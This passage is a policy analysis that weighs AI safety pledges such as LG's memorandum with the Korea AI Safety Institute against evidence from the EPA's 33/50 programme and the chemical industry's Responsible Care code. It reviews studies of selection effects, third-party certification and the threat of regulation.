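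On this evidence, public pledges are better at getting companies to publish documents, and testing agreements are better at getting them to fix products. LG's memorandum doesn't seem to have either advantage so far. LG and the Korea AISI could improve it considerably by publishing its text and an annual list of the products the institute has examined.

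## What voluntary pollution programmes achieved in the chemical industry

The earliest testing agreements between AI companies and safety institutes date from 2024, so nobody has been able to measure their long-run effects. Economists have had decades to study two American programmes in which companies volunteered to pollute less. Pollution fell under both, but it is much harder to tell whether companies cut it because they had signed up.

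### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in 1991 to cover 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, mercury, lead and the solvent toluene. EPA wanted national releases of these chemicals to fall 33% below their 1988 level by 1992 and 50% below it by 1995. It counted both what factories released on site and what they sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal.

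In March 1991, EPA began writing to chief executives, starting with about 500 of the largest polluters. It asked companies to set their own goals, according to EPA's *The 33/50 Program*. Almost 1,300 companies joined, only 13% of those eligible, but their factories accounted for more than 60% of the 1988 releases.

A company faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out later (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011, *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*). It didn't have to set a numerical target. The EPA offered good publicity, certificates, and a way to share information about cleaner technology.

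The programme's great strength was its data. Federal law already required factories above a certain size to report their own releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not they joined the programme. Publicity of this kind had worked before. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes an advertisement that named leading polluters, after which the most prominent ones immediately approached EPA and pledged to improve.

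The programme therefore made clear most of what LG's announcement left open. Each company was to cut its releases by a set date, and anyone could look up the result. The programme did not specify what would happen if a company failed. Of the 779 companies whose pledges EPA could measure against 1988, 186 missed them, and those 186 companies' combined releases rose slightly between 1990 and 1995.

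### How much of the fall came before the programme

EPA (1999) reported that releases fell from 1,496 million pounds in 1988 (about 680,000 tonnes) to 672 million in 1995. That is a fall of 824 million pounds, or 55%, and the country had reached the 50% target a year early. But EPA's own yearly figures show that the programme can't have caused all of it:

- By 1990, before the programme began, releases had already fallen by 231 million pounds, which is 28% of the total fall.
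- Between 1990 and 1995, releases of two ozone-depleting chemicals fell by about 160 million pounds, or 19% of the total. The United States was banning their production under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, so most of this would have happened anyway.
- The other 15 chemicals account for the remaining 433 million pounds, or 53%.

Even the 53% figure probably overstates the programme's effect. The largest single-year fall in releases came in 1991, but EPA didn't invite most companies until July of that year. Companies that never joined also cut their releases considerably.

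| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Fall, 1988 to 1990 | 20.5% | 7.1% |
| Average fall per year | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Fall, 1990 to 1995 | 54.6% | 35.8% |
| Average fall per year | 14.6% | 8.5% |

Participants were already improving faster than non-participants before the programme began. Their lead was 7.2 percentage points a year before the programme and 6.1 points a year during it, so this simple comparison gives no sign that joining sped up their improvement. Joining appears to have made a big difference only if the earlier years are left out.

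The signers' early lead over non-signers is a selection effect, meaning that it existed before they signed, so signing did not cause it. The 1988 baseline made the problem worse, because a company that had cut its releases in 1989 could join in 1991 and take credit for those cuts.

The comparison is crude, since it ignores differences in company size and industry. Some companies may also have reacted to the EPA's letter without formally joining, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

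### Why the studies disagree

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied firms in the chemical industry and found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in releases from 1991 to 1993. To correct for selection, they estimated each firm's likelihood of joining from its characteristics and used that estimate to calculate the effect of joining. They also found that participation reduced firms' current return on investment but improved their expected long-run profitability. The short-term cost is some evidence that participants made a real effort.

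Shanti Gamper-Rabindran's *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce pollution?* (2006) was less favourable. According to Bi and Khanna's *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (2008), she left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals, compared emissions before and after the programme, and found that it had significantly reduced releases in some industries but not in others. The results also differed between types of release, such as those to air and water. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013) lists her study among those that found the programme ineffective.

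The choice of chemicals explains part of the disagreement, because a study that includes the ozone depleters may credit the programme with the effects of a treaty. The treatment of earlier trends matters too. When Vidovic and Khanna looked at more industries in 2007, the effect that Khanna and Damon had found disappeared once they allowed for cuts made before the programme and for changes that affected every firm in a given year. (Two different Khannas worked on this question: Madhu Khanna with Damon and Bi, and Neha Khanna with Vidovic.)

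Researchers also disagreed about who had taken part. A company could count as a participant even if only one of its factories took part. In Bi and Khanna's data, participating companies owned 5,832 facilities, of which only 1,033 had joined individually. Earlier studies treated all the facilities as participants, which could make a real effect look smaller.

Bi and Khanna followed 12,463 facilities and found that those that joined the programme cut their releases at a rate 35% higher than the others. For example, if non-participants cut their releases by 10% a year, participants would have cut theirs by 13.5%. The effect extended to the 15 chemicals the treaty didn't cover. However, only facilities that joined in 1991 did significantly better, and those that joined later did about as well as those that never joined. The published version, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary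 33/50 Program*, also found faster cuts among participants, but the effect was weaker in company-level data.

Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study also used data on individual facilities, but found no effect. It covered 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined, and compared those that made their own commitment with those that didn't. This removes many differences between companies. But a parent that had made a pledge could have cut pollution at any of its facilities, including those in the comparison group, so the study could miss an effect that came through the parent company.

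The programme probably caused some extra cuts, mainly at factories that joined early, but these cuts were almost certainly much smaller than the 55% fall suggests.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry itself wrote the second programme, Responsible Care. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash observes in a chapter published by the National Academies that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and officials distrust.

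By the end of 1989, the industry's main American trade association had made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no required level of emissions. One code told companies to keep reducing waste without saying by how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment. One of the association's board members called Responsible Care's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

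King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked, using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for much more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored the facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

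Companies with worse scores were more likely to be members in 1990, and in the main analysis members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year, while companies' yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4 points. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test had little data to draw on because few companies joined or left during the period. King and Lenox call the support for slower improvement weak, and are more confident that membership didn't help.

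The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so a trade association could have presented Responsible Care as a great success. But non-members improved faster after 1990, while members improved at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

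Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that selection could distort these results in either direction. The programme will look worse than it is if companies join because they find it hard to cut pollution and want advice, and better than it is if they join because they were about to cut pollution anyway.

To get round this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for things that would push a company to join without directly affecting the plant they were measuring. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow, but that pressure doesn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana. They can therefore use the Louisiana plant to help measure the effect of membership, provided that Dow doesn't copy the cleaner technology there.

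With this method and 2,735 plants, they found no sign that membership reduced pollution per employee. Their 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, which rules out a large benefit and so is stronger evidence than King and Lenox had.

### What outside certification changed

King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry responded constructively to the criticism after some initial resistance. In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007. The association also had reason to reform because its old codes no longer required much beyond the law. Vidovic and colleagues report that laws and regulations covered 75% of the original Responsible Care activities by 2002, up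 from 13% in 1988.

King was optimistic about the new version and cited research showing that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. Later studies of outcomes were disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

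The likely reason is that the programme required no particular level of emissions. Auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. LG's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for managing AI has the same limitation.

Certificates of this type can still be useful. Vidovic and colleagues describe the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and both found that certified facilities cut pollution more than others. Auditing procedures may therefore help in some circumstances, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the result.

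### The threat of regulation

Companies may volunteer because they expect a law if they don't. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014) lists this among the motives researchers have proposed, along with saving money, impressing customers and hiding a poor record. Khanna and Damon found that the prospect of avoiding liabilities and the costs of mandatory regulation gave firms a strong incentive to join 33/50. Congress had included the programme's chemicals in a list of hazardous air pollutants it added to the Clean Air Act in 1990, and companies expected strict technical standards for them later. EPA said that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008), but a company that cut its emissions early would still have less to do when the standards arrived.

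The threat of a law makes the effect of signing harder to measure, because the law would apply to everyone and so companies that didn't sign also have a reason to improve. If both groups improve equally, the voluntary programme added little, even though the policy as a whole worked well. A study of signers alone would include the effect of the threat in its estimate of the pledge's effect.

The American nuclear industry is the best example of a threat that made self-regulation work. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear operators set up their own body to inspect plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged that this body had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It twice passed its assessment to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry was also small and faced little economic competition, so its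 success doesn't prove that a threat would be enough elsewhere.

Evidence from Tox-Minus, a voluntary programme run by the state of Ohio, is weaker. According to the EPA summary of *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016), the degree of regulatory attention appeared to matter, and participants cut emissions covered by the Clean Air Act significantly more than non-participants.

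### When voluntary programmes worked better

Measurable targets help, mostly because they let regulators see which companies fall short. In EPA's 33/50 programme, companies with measurable pledges cut releases by 56% between 1990 and 1995, compared with 49% for participants with vaguer commitments. That gap is modest, and more determined companies may have chosen clearer targets. But measurable targets also allowed EPA to identify 186 companies that had missed theirs.

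Public data probably matter more than targets, especially if companies must publish them whether or not they sign a pledge. Vidovic and Khanna cite research showing that American companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions were biased in their own favour. The Toxics Release Inventory also covered non-participants, so anyone could see that they had been improving too. An AI pledge under which only signers publish results would not allow this comparison.

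The value of outside checks depends on what the checkers measure and what they can do about a bad result. King and Lenox recommend "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and are independent enough to be honest about it. These could be regulators, private certifiers, campaign groups or the press. Responsible Care's auditors were outsiders, but their job didn't include judging emissions. A safety institute that tests a finished product is closer to what King and Lenox recommend, particularly if it can publish the result.

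The other conditions work much better when there is a credible legal alternative. A company can often survive a week of bad publicity for missing a public target, but it will take the target more seriously if missing it is likely to bring an inspection or a stricter law. The effect of this condition is the least certain, however, because governments rarely threaten a law without also changing other things that affect companies.

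### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pollution can be measured in kilograms, but researchers still had to decide how harmful a kilogram of one chemical was compared with a kilogram of another, and the toxicity scales that King and Lenox compared agreed only partly. AI risk has no agreed unit at all. A count of identified risks, like LG AI Research's, is no substitute because it depends on how hard staff look for them.

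Consumer electronics also has no equivalent of the 1988 baseline. Nobody recorded how often home assistants or robots failed before their makers began signing pledges, so a researcher couldn't separate progress made before the pledges from progress made afterwards, as one can with 33/50. A television's voice assistant can change with every software update, whereas a chemical plant may make the same product for decades.

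Researchers would also have only one memorandum from a consumer electronics maker to study, LG's, and no statistical method can estimate an average effect from one company. Even with data on 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger couldn't rule out a small benefit. The serious harms that institutes worry about are also rare, so a company could go years without an accident by luck. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few are measured as closely as chemicals.

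Some parts of AI safety can be counted, however. An institute could test whether a robot stops when a child shouts at it, repeating the test a thousand times on robots from several manufacturers, including some that had not signed an agreement. Tests before an agreement and again two years later would give the institute a baseline, and the manufacturers that had not signed would provide a comparison group. The results would cover only that danger, and the institute would have to replace its secret test recordings regularly.
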